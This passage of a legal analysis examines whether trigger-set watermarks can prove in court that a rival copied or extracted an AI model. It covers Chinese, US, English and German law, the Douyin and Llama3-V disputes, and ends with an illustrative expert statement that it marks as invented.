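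3. Yiruike said that an outside firm had developed its model independently, but it produced no adequate records of design, training data or tuning. National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025) adds that it submitted no evidence of substantial differences between the models.

The appeal court concluded that copying was "highly probable" and that Yiruike had to bear the consequences of its lack of evidence, according to the English version of the Supreme People's Court's summary in *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025* (China IP Law Update, 2025).

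The court applied Article 2 of China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law, a general clause covering conduct that breaches business ethics and harms competitors. It held that Douyin had invested heavily in the model and that the model's architecture and parameters gave Douyin a competitive advantage worth protecting. Yiruike had avoided the cost of the drawings and the training, then competed for the same users.

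The copyright claim failed, but the official summaries do not explain why. 廖 criticises the court for not properly determining whether the specialised intellectual property laws could apply before it relied on the general clause. The case is therefore good authority that an owner can win without copyright, but only weak support for any view on whether copyright covers weights.

The proof did not use a trigger set. The shared flaws in the pictures come closest to one, since they resemble a fingerprint. But the experts could compare the internals of both models, which an owner who can only send queries cannot do.

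廖 also finds that comparison odd, because the "parameters" that the court listed included the number of channels in each convolutional layer, the size of its grids, the step by which they move, and the padding around the picture. An engineer chooses these settings before training starts, and two companies that start from the same published network will share them even if neither copied the other. Yiruike did argue that Douyin's model derived from an open-source one, but the court rejected this for lack of proof. If the comparison rested mainly on such settings, it was much better evidence of a shared design than of copied weights. Trigger answers depend on the learned weights, so a trigger set could have provided the missing evidence about them.

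Article 2 is also limited as a general remedy because the owner has to show competition and harm. 廖 asks what would happen if a copyist used the weights in an unrelated field, or if a hacker published them for no money. Still, the ruling carries weight in China because the Supreme People's Court included it in September 2025 among its typical cases, which it publishes so that lower courts apply the law consistently.

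### Trade secrets

Trade secret law protects valuable information that its holder keeps confidential. It requires no author and no originality, so it suits weights better than copyright does. In *人工智能（AI）创新的商业秘密保护*, 吴 and 郑 (2026), of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, call it an important route for protecting core AI assets. Their first example is a case about a recommendation algorithm that a company used in its news app and writing robot. The defendant's development team overlapped with the claimant's. 吴 and 郑 conclude from the case that an algorithm can qualify as a trade secret even if it uses existing models.

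Two cases in the Supreme People's Court's 2025 list help owners of models by analogy, though neither concerns AI. In one, former employees of a compressor manufacturer took its software and engineering data on impellers. The court awarded about 166 million yuan, roughly a hundred times what Douyin received. In the other, the court held that a process for purifying a protein could be secret as a whole even if parts of it were public. A developer who uses a private recipe to train a published network design could make a similar argument. MLex's *China charts broader trade secret protection for specialized AI models* also reports what China's market regulator calls the first trade secret enforcement case over an industry-specific large model, where protection extended beyond source code.

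The weakness of a trade secret claim is that it requires secrecy. Douyin sent its model to every user's phone to run locally. 廖 doubts that such a file counts as confidential, and adds that a rival who extracts it from a lawfully obtained app may be reverse engineering, which Chinese trade secret law allows. An owner who has published weights for anyone to download has no secret left. A leak can have much the same effect. Meta released the parameters of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers in 2023, and somebody posted them online within a week.

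An owner who keeps the model file on a private server and answers queries is in the best position. In that case, a high trigger match is strong evidence that the file got out. But the match doesn't show how it got out, and a trade secret claim usually depends on that. The owner still needs access logs, records of an employee's downloads or a timeline that points to a particular person.

### Contracts, licences and patents

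A contract can forbid conduct that copyright law allows. Suppose a developer supplies a model to ten customers under a licence that bars them from passing it on. If the developer puts a different trigger set in each copy, a match identifies the customer whose copy leaked, and the developer can sue that customer for breach of contract whether or not anyone owns the weights.

However, a contract binds only its parties, not a stranger who receives the leaked file. 廖 notes that supervision is also hard at scale, citing Alibaba's open Qwen models, which people have downloaded over 600 million times and turned into more than 170,000 derived models.

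McCabe has the opposite concern, that contracts may give owners too much protection. AI companies' standard terms reserve whatever their systems learn and restrict competitive use, which gives the companies exclusive control that copyright does not. McCabe does not consider such terms illegitimate, but wants courts to examine them more closely before enforcing them, partly because federal copyright law may override contracts that recreate rights it excludes. Defendants will surely raise that argument against an owner who relies on licence terms alone.

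Breach of a licence can also support a claim in unfair competition. The Beijing collection describes a company that recorded 1,505 hours of Mandarin speech and published 200 hours of it under an open licence. A rival offered the 200 hours for download on its own site. The Beijing Internet Court held that the recordings were not an original compilation and were no longer secret, so the copyright and trade secret claims both failed. But it treated compliance with the licence as a test of business ethics, found unfair competition and awarded 102,300 yuan including costs. A developer who publishes weights under a licence might make a similar argument in China.

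An independent developer can infringe a patent without copying anything, so a trigger match is irrelevant to a patent claim, except perhaps as evidence that the defendant knew what it was doing. The UK Supreme Court made patents on neural networks easier to obtain in February 2026, when it held in *Emotional Perception* that a claim that includes hardware is not automatically excluded as a mere computer program. 邵 (2025), in *欧盟人工智能大模型的知识产权保护路径及中国方案*, finds that the European Patent Office's revised standards have opened a similar route, but that protection covers only specific applications of a model. 廖 doubts that a patent can cover the trained parameters themselves.

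### Extracted models

An owner whose model was extracted has much less to point to than one whose model file was stolen, because a comparison like the one in the Douyin case would find different parameters and, if the copyist chose another design, a different architecture. The EU database right would not help either, because the new file contains none of the owner's parameters.

The copyist took the model's answers, and Karim doubts that anyone owns those. A classifier's answer is a single word such as "frog", and copyright does not protect a correct label because it is a fact about the picture. A language model's answers are longer, but most copyright offices deny protection to text without a human author. Karim reasons that if copyright does not cover the answers, training on them does not infringe it, at least under traditional doctrine. The UK's rule on computer-generated works might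 cover some longer answers until Parliament removes it.

Of the service's answers, the trigger answers are the most useful as evidence of copying, but they do not strengthen the owner's right to what the rival copied. A wrong label picked by a hash or a random draw contains less human authorship than almost anything else the service produces.

Karim compares extraction to a student attending a professor's public lectures, taking careful notes and building a condensed course from them. The comparison fits someone who uses an open service within its rules, but it fits less well when a company gains access through thousands of fraudulent accounts, as Anthropic alleges its competitors did. Even then, the wrong is the deception and the breach of the terms of service, not copyright infringement.

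A contract is therefore the most natural basis for a claim over an extracted model. DAWN suits such a claim well because a match points to the customer who accepted the terms. The claim becomes difficult again if that customer passed the answers to another company before anyone trained on them.

Unfair competition law might also cover extraction. The Beijing court objected that Yiruike had saved the cost of data and training and drawn away Douyin's users, and a company that extracts a model does both. 廖 cites commentators who suspect that Yiruike trained on the effect's output and never copied the file. If they are right, the court penalised extraction without realising it, which 廖 thinks would be a mistake. 廖's proposed exclusive right would last ten years, cover only the taking and use of the parameters, and permit reverse engineering for research, evaluation and safety testing. Training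 on a model's output would fall outside it and need separate rules.

In the official account of the case, 中共北京市委全面依法治市委员会办公室 also warns against treating unfair competition law as a universal remedy, and says courts should accept similarity that comes from research on public technology or from legitimate improvement. A company that queries a rival's public service and trains on the answers could claim to be doing that kind of research, and the Douyin ruling does not settle whether that claim would be correct.

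## Would a court accept the match as evidence of copying?

An owner who sues for breach of a licence, theft of a trade secret or unfair competition has to prove that the defendant took the model. No court appears to have ruled on a trigger set, so the best guide is how courts treat other technical evidence.

A court first decides whether to hear the evidence at all (admissibility), then how persuasive it is (weight). A match of 96 triggers out of 100 could be admissible and carry great weight, but the owner could still lose if the defendant had a licence.

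### The American rule on experts

In a US federal court, an engineer who sent the pictures and wrote down the labels can testify to that as an ordinary witness. Explaining how often an independent model would give the same labels requires an expert. Under *Rule 702* of the Federal Rules of Evidence (U.S. Code, 2023), the party calling the expert must show it is more likely than not that the testimony will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case.

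The words "more likely than not" were added in 2023. Before then, many courts treated these requirements as matters of weight for the jury (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). An owner with a badly designed test can therefore no longer count on getting it before a jury and arguing about its flaws there.

A trial judge can admit expert testimony without finding that it is correct. The committee notes printed in the U.S. Code quote an appeals court's view that reliability is a lower standard than correctness, and they describe exclusion as the exception. Lawyers normally challenge weak but admissible evidence through cross-examination. But the notes also quote the same court's warning that any unreliable step makes the testimony inadmissible. In a trigger-set test, those steps include choosing the pictures, drawing the labels, dating the list, sending the queries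 and calculating the odds. If the owner chose the labels after querying the rival's model, a correct binomial calculation wouldn't make the testimony admissible.

### The Daubert factors

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court listed five things a judge may consider: whether the method can be tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, its error rate, the standards that govern its use, and whether specialists generally accept it. No single factor is decisive, and judges can consider others.

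Trigger sets do well on testability. The theory predicts a specific rate at which unrelated models will match, and experiments by Poursiami and colleagues agreed with it. The defendant's expert should also be able to repeat the test, which is awkward for an owner who wants to keep the trigger list secret. The usual compromise is a court order that lets the experts, but not the rival's engineers, see the list.

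Researchers have published and criticised the basic method for years. Lee and colleagues found in 2021 that the original papers on ten of 11 schemes had each tried at most three of the six attacks already known. All 11 schemes were vulnerable to at least two of the six. A defendant would certainly quote their conclusion that these watermarks were far from ready for real use. But those attacks help a thief hide a mark or add a second one, and don't make an innocent model score highly on a trigger list dated before that model existed. Liu and colleagues' work on false ownership claims is more useful to an innocent defendant. To answer it, the owner's expert must show how the labels were drawn.

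Good and bad tests differ most on the error rate factor. If each trigger label was drawn separately at random, the expert can calculate the false positive rate. Otherwise the expert has only the scores of whatever independent models were available. The rate of missed copies is usually unknown, but that matters mainly when the score is low and the owner wants to argue that the model was copied anyway.

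The owner has few standards to cite. MPAI's specification contains no procedure for a judge to follow, and the procedures in DAWN and GENIE are academic designs. An expert can partly make up for this by writing down a procedure before the first query and following it.

Trigger-set evidence has only partial general acceptance. Researchers routinely use trigger sets and accept that a high match on a well-made set points to a common origin, but they disagree about thresholds and about how well the watermarks last. Forensic examiners have no established practice to draw on.

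The committee notes add two further questions that are closely relevant to trigger sets: whether the expert has accounted for obvious alternative explanations, and whether the gap between the data and the opinion is too great. The second would count against an expert who went straight from "the model gives these answers" to "the defendant stole the file".

A federal judge would probably admit a test with randomly drawn labels, a dated trigger list and an outside expert, and leave any remaining objections to cross-examination. A test that used altered photographs, with labels chosen to suit them and no independent models for comparison, should be excluded on error rate alone.

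### The stalled rule on machine evidence

Rule 702 governs expert testimony, so it doesn't clearly apply when someone offers a machine's output without an expert. For example, a company might sell a tool that sends the triggers to a suspect model and prints "copy detected", and an employee who doesn't know how the tool works might read the result out in court. Proposed Rule 707 would have required such output to meet the standards of Rule 702.

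The committee published the proposal for comment in August 2025. On 7 May 2026 it decided not to recommend action yet, and rewrote the draft. The new version covers "artificial intelligence" instead of "machine-generated" evidence, requires notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system works. According to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the Justice Department had opposed even publishing the original because it thought Rule 702 already covered the problem.

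Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated in May that any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect. The committee scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule is needed, according to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, a paper from the lawyers' advocacy group LCJ. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* has since described officials as moving closer to shelving the project.

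This matters little to an owner who calls an expert, because Furman confirms that Rule 702 already applies when a testifying expert uses AI to reach a conclusion. It matters more to a defendant when an employee presents the printout instead of an expert.

The law professor Jeffrey Bellin would close the gap differently. The abstract of his article, reproduced in *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (Solum, 2026), proposes extending the hearsay rule to statements by AI. Hearsay is, roughly, an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it asserts is true. The trigger labels would probably fall outside the rule, since nobody offers the answer "frog" to prove that a blob is a frog. The printed verdict "copy detected" would be hearsay, because the owner would be offering it as true.

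### A forensic score for watermarks in text

*AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (Tamim and Khan, July 2026) evaluates watermark evidence against Daubert and a guide from NIST, the US standards agency, that divides digital forensics into collection, examination, analysis and reporting. It tests whether watermarks in generated text, which are statistical patterns in a language model's choice of words, can show that a machine wrote a passage. It does not test trigger sets or address whether one model came from another.

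Each watermark was scored from 0 to 5 on 12 criteria, for a maximum of 60 points. To count as conditionally ready for court, a method needs at least 40 points and must also meet three requirements: documented error rates, repeatable results, and a limit on how often an attack raises the detection score instead of lowering it.

For the experiment, they generated 30 marked passages with each of three methods and had a small language model reword them while keeping the meaning. They discarded rewordings that strayed too far from the original or barely changed it, which left 846.

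| Watermark | Marked passages missed before rewording | Detections lost after rewording | Reworded human texts wrongly flagged | Score out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 21 of 30 | 100 of 100 | 0 of 237 | 37 |
| Unigram | 25 of 30 | 41 of 41 | 0 of 237 | 40 |
| SynthID-Text | 24 of 30 | 58 of 59 | 10 of 184 | 35 |

All three methods passed on testability and peer review, failed on error rate and standards, and got a partial mark for general acceptance. Unigram reached the 40-point threshold even though it missed the most passages. Tamim and Khan themselves take this as a sign that a useless method can still score well.

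The experiment is small. The passages were only 50 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), which gives a statistical detector little evidence. The detectors recognised nine, five and six of the original passages, so the 200 tests of whether a detection survived rewording come from 20 passages. Tamim and Khan also used a single random seed and an open-source version of SynthID-Text instead of Google's own system.

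The removal figures don't carry over to trigger sets. Anyone can reword a passage, and the passage is all the evidence, whereas a copyist who wants to weaken a trigger set has to change the model without ruining its performance. Successful removal also makes the test miss a copy, so it doesn't help a defendant whose model scored 96 out of 100.

The failure on standards does apply to trigger sets, since they have no agreed procedure either. The complaint that error rates shift with the configuration also applies, except where the labels are random and the rate can be calculated. Tamim and Khan also point out that a detected watermark might have come from distillation or deliberate forgery, and the same is true of a trigger match. They hashed their files at every stage and ran each experiment twice to confirm that the output was identical, and both practices are worth adopting.

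### England, Germany and China

English civil courts have no equivalent of a Daubert hearing in most cases. A party needs the court's permission to call an expert, the court limits expert evidence to what the case reasonably requires, and the expert's duty to the court overrides any duty to the client. The judge normally decides without a jury, so most objections to a trigger set would affect how much weight the judge gives the evidence rather than whether it is admitted. In patent cases, a party who wants to rely on an experiment must give the other side notice with full details, a procedure that would suit a trigger-set test.

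A German court usually appoints its own expert and treats a report commissioned by a party as part of that party's argument. An owner's private test would therefore mainly help persuade the court to order its own. The owner can give the trigger list to the court's expert, which solves the secrecy problem. German copyright law also lets a claimant who shows a sufficient probability of infringement demand an inspection, which might give the owner access to the rival's model file. But the claimant needs a copyright, and copyright may not cover the trained weights.

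Chinese courts often send technical questions to outside appraisal bodies, and their intellectual property judges can call on technical investigation officers. The Supreme People's Court's rules on online litigation allow a court to accept that data on a blockchain has not changed since it was stored. That helps show when the owner committed to a list, but not whether the owner compiled it honestly. A trigger match would fit easily among the kinds of evidence that the Beijing courts combined in the Douyin case.

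### Llama3-V and the bamboo slips

The closest dispute never reached a court. In May 2024 three developers, two of them Stanford students, released Llama3-V, a model that answers questions about pictures. Users soon noticed that its code and configuration closely resembled those of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a model from Tsinghua University's language-processing laboratory and the company ModelBest.

The MiniCPM team then produced what amounted to an accidental trigger set. They had trained their model to read characters from the Tsinghua bamboo slips, a collection of ancient Chinese texts, using images they had scanned and labelled themselves and never published. Llama3-V could read the characters too. On 1,000 of the images, its answers matched MiniCPM's 87 per cent of the time, while those of other models built on Llama 3 never did. The two students apologised and withdrew the model within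 days.

The other Llama 3 models served as the independent models here. Comparing against them ruled out the shared base model as an explanation, which a defendant would have raised first. But the comparison did not show how an independent model that had learned to read the slips would score. Most of the matching answers were correct, and two models that read the same script well should agree. The many mistakes shared by the two models in dispute were better evidence. Randomly drawn labels avoid the problem of two models agreeing because both are correct.

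Anyone could download MiniCPM's weights, so access was not in doubt, and downloading them was not theft. The complaint was that the developers had presented somebody else's model as their own. A match could convince the public of this, but a claimant in court would still have needed to show that the developers had broken a licence term or a law.

### Munich and London

Courts have begun to infer what a model contains from its outputs, though in disputes over training data. On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, the German music rights society, against OpenAI, whose ChatGPT had reproduced song lyrics. The court compared the lyrics in the training data with the outputs and found the texts too long and complex to match by coincidence. It concluded that the model contained a copy of the lyrics. *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026)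 compares this with the 2025 English ruling in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, which held that an image generator was not an infringing copy of the pictures used to train it.

The Munich court's reasoning has the same form as a trigger-set argument: the output is too unlikely to be chance, so it came from the source. But OpenAI had trained on the lyrics, so it was clear how they got into ChatGPT. In a trigger-set case, the main dispute is how the answers got into the suspect model.

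American courts have not yet decided when a model contains a copy of a work. Lemley and Cooper expect them to find a copy only where the work is straightforward to extract. Getting 96 planted answers with 100 queries is straightforward, so under that test the suspect model contains a copy of the owner's trigger answers. That would not show that the defendant had copied the owner's weights.

### Innocent explanations

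An expert who has only the score can't exclude any of the following.

- **A shared base model.** Two companies may both have started from the same public model. If the owner planted the triggers after downloading it, the base will match only by chance, so the expert should run the triggers on the base. If the mark was already in the base, every model built on it will match.
- **Shared training data.** Ordinary photographs in common won't produce random answers in common. The trigger pictures themselves might, if a contractor sold both companies the same collection with the owner's triggers in it, or if the owner's marked data leaked onto the web. The defendant's training files can settle this, and the expert can search them for the pictures.
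- **A licensed copy.** The defendant may have bought the model from the owner or from a customer who had the right to resell it. Its service may also simply pass each picture to the owner's paid service and return the answer. In either case the match is real, and the dispute is about the contract.
- **A list chosen after the fact.** Only a commitment dated before the rival's launch rules this out.

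The defendant can also claim that the owner's model derives from the defendant's. A score can't show which model came first, so both sides need dated records.

### How to state the number

For 100 random labels from ten classes, an independent model would match 96 or more of them less than once in 10^89 tests. This is the probability of the match if the model is independent. An expert must not confuse it with the probability that the model is independent given the match, which also depends on why the owner suspected this company and how many other companies' models the owner tested.

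English courts have dealt with the same confusion over DNA evidence. In *R v Doheny and Adams* (1996), the Court of Appeal held that a scientist should explain how often a matching profile occurs in the population, but should not give an opinion on how likely it is that the defendant left the stain. A trigger-set expert can likewise explain how often independently trained models would agree this closely, without giving an opinion on how likely it is that the model was copied.

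The expert should also avoid relying on the 10^89 figure. If there is one chance in 1,000 that someone leaked the list, mixed up the files or sent the queries to the owner's server by mistake, then the probability of a high match from an innocent model is about one in 1,000, however small the binomial figure is. Beyond a few dozen matches, better controls strengthen the evidence far more than extra triggers, which add almost nothing.

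Decoys are a control that is easy to add. The owner commits to a second set of pictures, with labels drawn in the same way, but never trains the model on them. A copy should match the trained pictures and do no better than chance on the decoys. If the suspect model matches both, it got the answers from the list rather than from the owner's model.

### A model expert statement

The companies, dates and scores in this example are invented. Company A owns a classifier with ten labels, and Company B runs the suspect service.

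> Company A asked me to test whether the classifier behind Company B's service derives from A's. My fee does not depend on the result. On 1 March 2025, A published a time-stamped hash of 200 abstract pictures and a written test procedure. The procedure sets the threshold at 30 matches in 100 and calculates each picture's label from its file and the next day's national lottery numbers, so A could not choose the labels. As the procedure specifies, A trained its model on 100 of the pictures and kept the other 100 as decoys. B opened its service on 10 November 2025. I have checked the files against the hash and recalculated every label. On 14 September 2026, I sent all 200 pictures to B's public service from my own computer, once each and in shuffled order. Neither company knew when I would do this. I saved and hashed every request and answer. A's server logs show no request for these pictures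 that day, so B's service was not passing them to A. B's service gave the assigned label for 96 of the 100 trained pictures and 13 of the 100 decoys. A's own model gives it for all 100 trained pictures. I ran the same pictures through 20 independent models, which were the public model from which both companies say they started and 19 that I trained on public data, using four network designs. They matched between 5 and 16 of the trained pictures. Twenty models are too few to establish a very low error rate, and I used them only to check that the labels behave like random ones. If B's model had no connection with A's model or its list, it would reach 30 matches about once in 40 million tests. A score of 96 would be far rarer, but I don't rely on how much rarer, because a leak or a handling error that I failed to detect is more likely than that. These figures are not the probability that B's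 model is independent. The result is what I would expect from a copy of A's model file, perhaps with some further training. In published tests on pictures of this kind, models trained on another model's answers matched far fewer, so I consider that route less likely, but I can't exclude it. A has told me that it tested four other services with this list before B's and that none scored above 15, and I have seen the records of those tests. My test does not show who took the model, when or how, whether B had permission, whether A owned the model, or whether the law protects it. I have not examined B's model file or its training data. If the court orders B to produce them, I would compare the weights with A's and search the data for the trigger pictures, and either result could change my opinion.
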